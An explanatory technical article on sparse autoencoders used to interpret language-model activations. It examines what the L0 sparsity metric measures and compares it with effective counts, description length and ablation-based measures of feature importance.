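# What the L0 norm measures in sparse autoencoders and when it misjudges feature importance

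## How a sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a few features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to interpret the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers, as a weighted sum of a few entries, called features, from a long learned dictionary. L0 is the number of features in the sum, and papers on SAEs usually report it with a measure of how accurate the approximation is.

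A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it computes a probability for every possible next one. Most current language models are transformers, in which each token has its own vector, called the residual stream. This vector starts as a stored representation of the token, and each layer adds to it. A layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes the vector after any layer as the starting vector plus the sum of everything the blocks have added so far. An SAE reads this vector, or the activation of a single block, at one chosen layer.

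Each number in an MLP activation belongs to one neuron. Some neurons come close to being large on one recognizable thing and near zero elsewhere, but many respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. If every neuron responded to only one thing, we could read an activation one number at a time and wouldn't need an SAE.

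The usual explanation is superposition. The model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, and the overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. For large language models this remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition, as a small example from Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the token after A with certainty but must otherwise split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the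 loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires on both contexts.

Concepts may line up with directions even if they don't line up with neurons. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in an activation, and an activation can contain a lot of that pattern, a little, or none. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of one vector for "country", one for "North America", one for "starts with C" and one for "noun". The idea that concepts are represented this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. It has good support for some concepts, since adding a single direction to a model's activations can change the model's behavior in the expected way, but there are known counterexamples for others. SAEs are based on this hypothesis and search for a set of directions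 that can rebuild any activation using only a few at a time.

### The encoder and the decoder

Call the activation $\mathbf{x}$, a vector of $d$ numbers. The SAE computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

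The first line is the encoder. Each of the $m$ rows of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ corresponds to one feature and holds a pattern that the encoder compares with the activation by a dot product. The vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ shifts each result, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed offset that the encoder subtracts at the start and the decoder adds back at the end. (Some SAEs skip the subtraction, which makes no difference in principle, because $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ can absorb it.) The resulting $m$ numbers are the pre-activations. The activation function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero, and the result is the code $\mathbf{f}$, the list of all feature activations for that token.

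The second line is the decoder. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is $\mathbf{d}_i$, the decoder direction of feature $i$. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the offset plus the sum of all the decoder directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, so a feature with zero activation adds nothing.

The number of features in the dictionary, $m$, is normally much larger than the number of dimensions in the activation, $d$. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one with 16 million features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. Infinitely many codes can give the same sum, so the activation alone generally doesn't determine the code. Only the requirement that nearly all entries be zero narrows the choice.

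The literature uses the word "feature" in two ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reserve it for what the model represents and call the SAE's units "latents". Here, a feature is one learned unit of an SAE, with an activation and a decoder direction, while a concept is whatever the model represents, whether or not people have a name for it. Training does not guarantee that features match concepts. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fires mostly on Arabic script, but in a random sample it stayed at zero on five instances of the prefix "al-", and a second Arabic feature fired on exactly those tokens. Training also does not produce a unique dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of its features come back.

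### Setting the number of active features

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets over billions of activations to make a loss small. In general form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f})$$

The first term is the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one; its mean over many tokens is the reconstruction error. The second term, $S$, grows as the code becomes less sparse, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. For a dictionary of a given size, accurate reconstruction and sparsity conflict, because using fewer features leaves more of the activation unexplained. The four common designs differ in $\sigma$ and in $S$. A toy example can show how, using a dictionary of five features and a token whose pre-activations are 4.0, 1.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −2.0.

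The original design uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the example, four features stay active. For $S$, the design uses the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the activations. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number does not change when an activation changes slightly, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The L1 norm has a slope everywhere above zero. However, an SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every decoder direction to get the same reconstruction for half the penalty, so researchers usually fix the decoder directions at length one. They set $\lambda$ rather than the number of active features, which they count after training. The penalty also shrinks features that should be large, and because ReLU cuts off only at zero, weak positive values remain in the code.

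TopK fixes the number of active features directly. For each token, $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and zeroes the rest. Gao and colleagues applied this method to language models, adapting it from the older k-sparse autoencoder. With $k = 2$, the example keeps 4.0 and 1.5 without shrinking them. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, so the loss is the reconstruction error plus a small auxiliary term that revives features that have stopped firing. Published values of $k$ commonly range from 32 to about 150. TopK's weakness is that it gives every token the same number of features, regardless of how much there is to represent.

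BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) lets the number of active features vary between tokens. It pools the pre-activations of a batch of $n$ tokens and keeps the largest $n \times k$. If a second token in the batch has pre-activations 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 0.2 and −1.0, and $k = 2$, the four largest values are 4.0 from the first token and 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 from the second, so the first token keeps one feature and the second keeps three. In a trained SAE, Bussmann and colleagues saw a single active feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The tokens with very few active features were mostly the marker that opens a text, where the activation holds little information.

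After training, the SAE switches to one fixed threshold for all features so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues estimate this threshold by taking the smallest activation kept in each batch and averaging over many batches. $k$ then holds only approximately, because the number of active features on a new text depends on how many pre-activations exceed the threshold. Every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for training and a threshold of this kind at inference.

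JumpReLU learns a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature during training. Pre-activations above the threshold pass unchanged, and those below it become zero. In the example, thresholds of 2.0 on the second feature and 0.2 on the third would keep 4.0 and 0.3 but drop 1.5, which neither TopK nor BatchTopK could do. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it with a penalty on L0 itself, $S(\mathbf{f}) = \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0$, which brings back the problem of the missing slope. The loss on any single token is flat, but moving a threshold slightly changes how many tokens fall on each side of it, so the expected loss over many tokens does have a slope. They estimate that slope from the tokens whose pre-activations land in a narrow window around the threshold. Each threshold then settles roughly where the reconstruction error added by zeroing one more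 activation equals $\lambda$, the penalty avoided by having one fewer active feature.

As with L1, the researcher controls the number of active features by adjusting $\lambda$ and may need several training runs to reach a target. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also describe a variant whose penalty grows with the distance from a chosen L0, which removes most of this trial and error.

### Two tests on the model itself

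None of these losses involves the model's predictions. An SAE is trained only on activations, so it could in principle learn patterns from the text that show up in the activations but don't affect the model's predictions. Checking whether they do requires putting the SAE's output back into the model.

The first test, splicing, evaluates the whole dictionary. A researcher runs text through the model up to the chosen layer, replaces the activation $\mathbf{x}$ with the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ at every token, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The score is the resulting increase in cross-entropy, the model's prediction loss, so a perfect reconstruction would score zero. For one token, cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a cross-entropy of 0.69 nats.

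A raw increase in the model's loss is hard to judge, so many papers convert it to a percentage by comparing it with the increase caused by replacing the whole activation with zeros. Zeroing the activation does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. On this scale, the 16-million-feature SAE of Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the original activation predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

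The second test judges one feature. Zero-ablation means setting a single feature's activation to zero and running the rest of the model. Because the decoder is a plain sum, this removes exactly $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$ from the reconstruction and touches nothing else in it. The ablation effect is the resulting change in the model's output or loss. Measured in cross-entropy, it is

$$\Delta_i = \text{CE}(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i) - \text{CE}(\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

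where CE stands for the cross-entropy after the remaining layers have run on the vector in brackets. A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the feature was helping the prediction, and a negative one that it was hurting. Both runs contain the same reconstruction error, so the difference isolates the feature. One can also subtract $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$ from the original activation and compare with the untouched model, which keeps the SAE's errors out of the experiment altogether.

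Bricken and colleagues set their Arabic-script feature to zero across a whole passage rather than at one token. In a short Arabic example, the model's predictions got worse for every token in Arabic script and better for a period, which Arabic shares with other scripts. The effects were larger where the feature was more active. The SAE's training did not use the model's predictions, so this is evidence that the model uses the feature's direction, at least for that feature in that small model.

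Reconstruction error treats errors of the same size equally in every direction, but cross-entropy depends on which directions the later layers use. An error along a direction they do not use does not affect the prediction, while an equally large error along one they depend on can change the next token. For SAEs of one design, however, the two measures move together. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the dictionary size, the rise in cross-entropy followed the reconstruction error along a clean curve.

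SAEs of different designs can have the same reconstruction error but raise the language model's cross-entropy by different amounts. In the same experiments, on OpenAI's older and much smaller GPT-2 Small, TopK SAEs with an L0 of 128 raised cross-entropy less than other designs with the same reconstruction error. A design with lower reconstruction error can even raise cross-entropy more. Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, at roughly matched L0 values of 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK had the lower reconstruction error every time, but it beat JumpReLU on cross-entropy only at an L0 of 16.

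## What L0 counts and what it leaves out

Researchers usually compare SAE designs at the same L0, as Bussmann and colleagues did with BatchTopK and JumpReLU. For a single token, L0 is the number of nonzero entries in the code:

$$\lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[f_i \neq 0]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[f_i \neq 0]$ is one if feature $i$ is active and zero if it isn't, so activations of 0.001 and 40 each add one to L0. In a TopK SAE, L0 is at most $k$ for each token, and it can be lower if the SAE also applies ReLU and the token has fewer than $k$ positive pre-activations.

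The name comes from a family of norms, $\lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_p = (\sum_i |f_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which includes L1 ($p = 1$) and L2 ($p = 2$), the ordinary length. As $p$ approaches zero, $|f_i|^p$ approaches one for every nonzero entry, however small, so the sum inside the brackets approaches the count of nonzero entries. This count isn't strictly a norm, because a norm has to double when every entry doubles. The codes (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2) both have an L0 of 2, while their L1 norms are 4 and 8. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) reviewed fifteen measures from signal processing and judged the count unsuited to most practical uses, because it gives an infinitesimal value the same weight as a large one.

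The L0 reported in a paper is nearly always a mean over many tokens, and it depends somewhat on which tokens the researchers include. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and left out the special tokens that pad a text or mark its start and end. The mean doesn't show how much L0 varies between tokens, and it can vary widely in a BatchTopK SAE. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore reports the standard deviation and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles next to the mean.

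### Mean L0 as a sum of firing frequencies

Imagine a table with one row for each token and one column for each feature, and a mark in every cell where the feature is active on the token. The number of marks in a row is that token's L0. The number of marks in a column, divided by the number of tokens, is that feature's firing frequency, $p_i$. Adding up the marks by rows or by columns gives the same total, so for $T$ tokens

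$$\text{mean L0} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f_i^{(t)} \neq 0\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i$$

This holds whether or not the features tend to fire together. For example, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, has 16,384 concepts whose frequencies are known in advance. Those frequencies fix the average number of concepts present at 34 per sample, so a concept appears in about 0.2% of samples on average.

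Mean L0 is the sum of the features' firing frequencies, and very different sets of frequencies can have the same sum. Suppose two dictionaries each have 1,000 features. In the first, 50 features fire on every token and the rest never fire. In the second, every feature fires on 5% of tokens. Both have a mean L0 of 50, but the first has the same active features on every token, so only the sizes of their activations can distinguish one text from another.

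Real dictionaries lie between these extremes, and a few features can supply a noticeable part of the total. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B and found that fewer than 0.06% of the features, or at most about 78, fired on more than 10% of tokens. All of these SAEs had an L0 below 100, so the average feature fired on less than 0.08% of tokens. A feature that fires on 10% of tokens therefore adds more than a hundred times as much to the mean L0 as the average feature does. Together, 78 such features would add 7.8 if each fired on 10% of tokens, and 39 if each fired on half. The true contribution can't be determined from the published share, which gives only a maximum number of these features and a minimum firing rate.

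These frequent features also tended to be harder to interpret. To discourage them, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the JumpReLU SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2*, which are for Google's Gemma 3 models, with one term that holds L0 near a target and another that penalizes high-frequency features. The second penalty is possible because each feature's frequency is its own term in the mean L0, and the method that gives L0 a usable gradient works on each term separately.

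Papers sometimes use "sparsity" for both L0, which is the number of features active on a token, and firing frequency, which is how often a feature fires across tokens. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) lists them as separate measures because an SAE with a low L0 can still contain features that fire on almost every token or never fire.

### L0 and dictionary width

The width of the dictionary, $m$, is the number of features available, while L0 is the number in use on a token. Researchers can vary the two independently, and have done so in recent releases. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* have target L0 values of 10, 50, 100 or 150 and widths from about 16,000 to about one million. In its notes to *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the part of the release for one of the chat models, Google groups the targets into small (10 to 20), medium (30 to 60) and large (60 to 150), and recommends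 medium for most tasks, with a width of 64,000 or 256,000. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team's release for seven of its own language models, uses TopK with $k$ set to 50 or 100 and widths from 32,000 to 128,000.

SAEs released in 2025 and 2026 typically have an L0 between 10 and 150, and 50 is a common choice. An L0 of 50 is about 0.3% of a dictionary of 16,000 features and 0.005% of a dictionary of one million. The percentage falls as the dictionary grows, but a person still has to read 50 features for each token.

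### Fifty active features, or about six

Suppose a token's code has 50 active features, of which five have an activation of 10 and 45 have an activation of 0.1. L0 is 50. The L1 norm is 5 × 10 + 45 × 0.1 = 54.5, which is a total size rather than a number of features. Dividing L1 by L0 gives 1.09, the mean size of an active feature, although no feature in this code has an activation anywhere near 1.09. (*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports this ratio as a check on whether training has shrunk the activations.)

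To get a number of features that takes size into account, we can use an effective count. The participation ratio is the squared sum of the activations divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i f_i\big)^2}{\sum_i f_i^2} = \frac{54.5^2}{5 \times 10^2 + 45 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{2970.25}{500.45} \approx 5.9$$

If $n$ features are active with equal activations, the participation ratio is exactly $n$. A value of 5.9 therefore means the code is about as concentrated as one with six equal activations. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) write this quantity as $(L_1/L_2)^2$ in *Beyond the Hard Budget* and describe it as a standard proxy for the effective number of active units.

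Entropy gives another effective count. Divide each activation by the total to get its share, $s_i = f_i / \sum_j f_j$, and compute

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i s_i \ln s_i\Big) \approx 8.0$$

This number also equals $n$ when $n$ activations are equal. The shares behave like probabilities. If we picked one unit of activation at random, the entropy would measure our uncertainty about which feature it came from, and the exponential of the entropy is the number of equally likely features that would leave us just as uncertain.

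With only the five strong features, all three counts would be 5. Adding the 45 weak ones raises the participation ratio to 5.9, the entropy count to 8 and L0 to 50. The weak features hold 8.3% of the total activation but only 0.09% of the sum of squares, so they barely affect a measure that squares the activations. All three counts come from one formula, $\big(\sum_i s_i^{\,q}\big)^{1/(1-q)}$, taken over the active features, with $q = 0$ for L0, $q = 2$ for the participation ratio and the limit at $q = 1$ for the entropy count. A larger $q$ gives small entries less weight. Ecologists use the same family, called Hill numbers, to count species when some are common and others rare.

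L0 counts every decoder direction used in the reconstruction, which is the number needed for storing the code or looking up every feature in it. The participation ratio and the entropy count measure how many features share most of the activation, and the entropy count is the better choice if a long tail of weak features should affect the result. The entropy count depends on how a paper defines each feature's share. Hurley and Rickard's version uses squared activations and would give about 5 instead of 8 on this code.

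Another option is to count only activations above a threshold. In this example, any threshold between 0.1 and 10 gives a count of 5, but few real codes have such a clear gap between small and large activations.

L0 also stays the same when activation shifts between active features. If a strong feature falls from 10 to 9 and a weak one rises from 0.1 to 1.1, the code becomes a little less concentrated and the participation ratio rises to 6.2, but L0 is still 50. Hurley and Rickard require a good sparsity measure to respond to such a transfer, which they call the Robin Hood criterion. Of the fifteen measures they compare, only the Gini index, also used to measure income inequality, meets all six of their criteria. The Gini index is awkward for SAEs, though, because another criterion requires that adding zeros make a list more sparse, and nearly all the entries in a dictionary of 32,768 features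 are zeros. The example code has a Gini index of 0.9997 and a code of 50 equal activations has 0.9985, so two codes score almost the same even though their active features are distributed very differently.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* shows that researchers can change how concentrated a code is without changing $k$. TopK training fixes the number of features it keeps, but it doesn't push the activation toward a few of them. Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty on the ratio of L1 to L2, computed before the TopK selection, and trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the image embeddings of three vision models. The codes became more concentrated, and reconstruction worsened less when the researchers kept a different number of features after training. Reconstruction accuracy at the original $k$ did not fall. For one model on ImageNet, with $k = 32$, the share of variance explained rose from 0.776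 to 0.800.

The same experiments show that weighting activations by size, rather than counting them equally, can change a result substantially. For each feature, Jacquier and colleagues took the ImageNet images that activate it and measured the fraction in the most common class among them. In an ordinary TopK SAE with $k = 128$, for the same vision model, the average fraction was 0.065 when every activation counted equally and 0.224 when each counted in proportion to its size. The weighted figure was higher in all nine combinations of model and $k$.

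Weighted and unweighted measures sometimes agree. Neuroscientists use a weighted measure called the Treves–Rolls index, which is based on the participation ratio divided by the number of entries. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) applies it to a neuron's responses across many images, which correspond to a column in the table of tokens and features. The paper compares the index with an unweighted measure, the share of neurons whose responses exceed a threshold. Both measures showed the same overall trend as the code grew from 2 to 2,048 units.

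### Sizes depend on the length of the decoder directions

Unlike L0, effective counts can change when we multiply a feature's activation by a constant and divide its decoder vector by the same constant, even though the reconstruction stays the same. The L1 norm shares this weakness.

If all decoder directions in the example have length one, we can shrink those of the 45 weak features to a hundredth of their length and multiply their activations by 100. All 50 activations are then 10. L1 rises from 54.5 to 500 and the participation ratio from 5.9 to 50, although every feature still adds the same vector. L0 stays at 50, because multiplying a nonzero number by 100 can't make it zero.

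In a ReLU SAE, scaling a feature's encoder row and bias makes this change. A JumpReLU SAE also needs the feature's threshold scaled. The reconstructed activations then stay the same on every token. In a TopK SAE, the change has to come after the selection, because TopK compares pre-activations across features and scaling them first would change which features it selects.

Activation sizes are comparable across features only if the decoder directions have equal length. McDougall and colleagues reset every direction to length one after each training step. For an SAE without this constraint, one can replace $f_i$ with $f_i \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$, the length of the vector that the feature adds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a version of the L1 penalty that uses this length, so rescaling doesn't change it. The same substitution makes the participation ratio and the entropy count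 unaffected by rescaling.

Even then, the activation sizes don't divide the reconstruction into separate shares. The squared lengths of the added vectors sum to the squared length of their total only if the vectors are at right angles, and a dictionary with more features than dimensions can't have all its directions at right angles. Two large activations along nearly opposite directions mostly cancel, though each is still measured as large.

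### The cost of a code in bits

L0 also leaves out how much information it takes to specify which features are active. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, make this precise by treating an SAE as a way of sending activations to another person. The sender transmits a code for each token, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activation. The description length is the number of bits sent. The sender also transmits the decoder, but only once, so it adds a negligible number of bits per token over a large data set. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing the SAE with the shortest description among those that reconstruct the activations equally well, which they call an MDL-SAE (for minimal description length).

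For each active feature, the sender has to give its activation, which takes some number of bits $B$, and its place in the dictionary, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits. This gives an approximate upper bound:

$$\text{DL} \lesssim \text{L0} \times (B + \log_2 m)$$

With $m$ = 32,768, or $2^{15}$, identifying one feature takes 15 bits, so identifying 50 takes at most 750. Since the order of the features doesn't matter, the sender can instead specify which set of 50 is active, which takes $\log_2 \binom{m}{50}$ bits, or about 536. In a dictionary of 1,048,576 features, the same calculation gives about 786. Two codes with an L0 of 50 can therefore differ by 250 bits per token, not counting the activation values. If each activation takes 7 bits and each feature is identified separately, the upper bound for 50 features in the smaller dictionary is 1,100 bits. The larger dictionary needs an L0 of about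 41 to match it.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare an existing SAE for GPT-2 with two extremes. The SAE has 25,000 features and an L0 of 65, and at 7 bits per activation its codes take about 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 numbers directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376. The other extreme is a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so L0 is always 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they multiply the 7 bits for the activation by the roughly 1,999 bits that identify the active feature, while the formula adds them. Adding gives about 2,006 bits, so the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a smaller margin. They acknowledge that the comparison also favors the SAE somewhat, because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance and the other two codes lose nothing.

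A dictionary can reach an L0 of 1, the lowest value for a useful code, by storing every case separately, but such a dictionary explains nothing. Gao and colleagues make the same point about their own comparisons, noting that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every activation perfectly and have no structure.

Ayonrinde and colleagues found a less extreme version in an experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths and L0 values that all reached the same reconstruction error. The narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and the wide ones with a low L0 learned features close to whole digits. The shortest description came from between these extremes, where the features looked like pen strokes that could be part of several digits. The experiment used one small data set and doesn't show that the shortest description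 gives the most interpretable features in a language model.

Their toy model of feature splitting shows why L0 and description length can rank two SAEs in opposite orders. Two concepts, A and B, can each be present or absent. One SAE has a feature for each concept, so by the frequency identity its mean L0 is $p_A + p_B$. The other has three features, for A alone, for B alone and for both together. Its mean L0 is $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$, where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that both are present. The two SAEs reconstruct equally well, but the second has a lower L0 if A and B ever occur together, so a penalty on L0 would always favor the third feature in that case.

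Replacing features A and B with three features, for A alone, B alone and both together, lowers L0 whenever the two sometimes occur together, but it doesn't always reduce description length. Reporting whether a feature with frequency $p$ is on takes an average of $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits per token. If A and B each occur on 10% of tokens and are independent, the split lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If they instead occur together on 8% of tokens, the split lowers L0 to 0.12 and description length to 0.685 bits, so a feature for the combination is worth having.

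This measure also distinguishes the two dictionaries of 1,000 features that had the same L0 of 50. Specifying which features are on takes no bits when the same 50 always fire, and about 286 bits per token when each of the 1,000 fires on 5% of tokens.

### From "active" to "important"

An effective count corrects for size, and description length corrects for width and frequency, but none of these measures accounts for how the model uses a feature. Ayonrinde and colleagues distinguish between reading features as results of the input, which researchers study through activation patterns, and as causes of the output, which they study by intervening. L0 belongs to the first reading because it records only whether the encoder gave a feature a nonzero value on a token. A feature's importance to the prediction depends on how later layers use its direction, and measuring that requires ablating the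 feature or estimating its effect.

To compare benchmarks, *Qwen-Scope* records which features are active at the last token of each test question and treats each one as a "micro-capability" that the question probes. The weakest feature that TopK keeps counts as much as the strongest. This may be good enough for measuring how much two benchmarks overlap, but a feature's presence in the set is not evidence that the model needed it to answer.

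The team also examined a response in which a Qwen3 model, prompted in English, had started mixing in Chinese. They ranked the features by activation and found one for Chinese text near the top. From the ranking, they knew only that the feature was strongly active, possibly because the response already contained Chinese words. They then suppressed the feature during generation, and the model answered in English.

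## Where small nonzero activations come from and what they carry

SAEs that combine ReLU with an L1 penalty often produce a few large activations and a long tail of small ones, as in the code with 45 activations of 0.1. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that these SAEs tend to have many weakly active features. The penalty itself produces much of this tail, and an SAE with a single feature can show how.

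### The L1 penalty on a single feature

Suppose the feature's decoder direction has length one and the model's activation contains an amount $x$ of that direction. The feature's activation $a$ can't be negative. For this feature, the training loss is

$$(x - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $a$ is $-2(x - a) + \lambda$, which is zero at $a = x - \lambda/2$. If $x$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, that value is negative and the best allowed choice is zero. The solution is therefore

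$$a = \max\left(0,\; x - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

which is a ReLU with a negative bias. With $\lambda = 1$, an input of 10 shrinks to 9.5, an input of 0.6 survives as 0.1, and anything up to 0.5 becomes zero. The penalty subtracts the same 0.5 from every surviving input, so the strong one loses 5% of its size and the weak one loses 83%. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage.

Turning the weak feature off would give a loss of 0.36, while an activation of 0.1 gives 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. Keeping the feature on therefore lowers the loss by only 0.01 but raises L0 by one. Inputs closer to the cutoff produce even smaller activations, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

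If the penalty is instead on the count itself, the loss becomes $(x - a)^2 + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[a \neq 0]$, and the penalty is the same for every nonzero activation. The best nonzero value is then $x$, which gives a loss of $\lambda$, while leaving the feature off gives a loss of $x^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the input of 0.6 gets an activation of zero, because $0.6^2 = 0.36$ is less than 1, and the input of 10 gets an activation of 10. The activation that minimizes this loss never falls between zero and $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

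The same value of $\lambda$ has different effects in the two penalties because L1 multiplies it by the total activation, while the count penalty multiplies it by the number of active features. But adjusting $\lambda$ doesn't remove the difference between the penalties. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the count penalty also has a cutoff of 0.5, and it leaves 0.6 unchanged. With L1, raising the cutoff always increases shrinkage. Dropping 0.6 requires raising $\lambda$ to 1.2, which shrinks 10 to 9.4.

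*AbsTopK* (2025) extends this reasoning to whole codes. A proximal operator takes an input and returns the best compromise between staying close to that input and keeping a penalty low. The paper proves that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK are each the proximal operator of some penalty that favors sparse codes. An SAE's encoder then amounts to one step of an iterative method for finding the best code. More steps would give more accurate codes but take more computation. One step would be enough if all the decoder directions were at right angles, but they can't be when there are more directions than dimensions.

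### Interference between features

Overlapping directions are a second source of small activations. Suppose the model's activation contains 10 units of one concept's direction, and the encoder row of a feature for a different concept has a dot product of 0.05 with that direction. That feature gets a pre-activation of 0.5 before its bias, even though its own concept is absent. Unless the bias or a threshold removes this value, the feature counts toward L0.

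Gao and colleagues describe a likely case in their SAEs for GPT-2 Small. The third most frequently active feature was always one for the first token of a text. Its activation on that token was usually between 14.6 and 14.8, but it was active on about 30% of all tokens, mostly with much smaller values that had no recognizable pattern. They conjecture that these small values are interference with the first-token direction. The SAEs also contained a feature pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. They couldn't interpret this feature either, but they suspect it cancels the unwanted activations of the first. If they are right, each feature adds one to L0 on such tokens, but together they add almost nothing to the reconstruction.

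These were TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, so getting rid of shrinkage doesn't get rid of small activations.

### Designs without shrinkage

TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token, even if some of them are small. Gao and colleagues point out that, without the encoder bias, a TopK SAE is the same as a JumpReLU SAE whose threshold changes with each token so that exactly $k$ features stay active. The threshold is low when a token has few strong pre-activations, which lets weak features stay active, but when there are many strong ones, TopK may remove values that carry information. The two most frequently active features in the GPT-2 SAEs track a token's position in the text, one growing toward the end and the other toward the beginning. Both would apparently have been active on more tokens if TopK hadn't removed their lower values.

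Gated SAEs use separate calculations for whether a feature is active and how large its activation is. For each feature,

$$f_i = \mathbf{1}[\pi_i > 0]\;\text{ReLU}(z_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the pre-activation of the gate and $z_i$ that of the magnitude path. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of $\pi_i$, so it can turn features off without shrinking the values that the decoder uses. The step function has no usable slope, so the gate needs its own training signal. An extra loss term provides it by requiring the positive gate values to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder.

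In the one-feature example, the gate could compute $x - 0.5$ and the magnitude path $x$. Inputs of 0.6 and 10 would then both pass through unchanged. The two paths share their encoder rows up to a scale factor, which makes a Gated SAE equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE, here with a threshold of 0.5. Unlike ReLU, both designs leave a gap between zero and a feature's smallest nonzero activation.

With a fixed threshold, L0 depends heavily on pre-activations close to that threshold. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs toward an L0 of 256 while adding random noise to the pre-activations. At the two highest noise levels, L0 was 122 and 203 because the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, L0 was 30% over the target.

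Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by checking whether different activation values for the same features would reconstruct the input better. They ran the encoder, recorded which features were active, and froze both that selection and the decoder. Then they adjusted the nonzero activations, keeping them positive, to minimize the reconstruction error. In the one-feature example, this procedure would turn 0.1 back into 0.6 and 9.5 back into 10.

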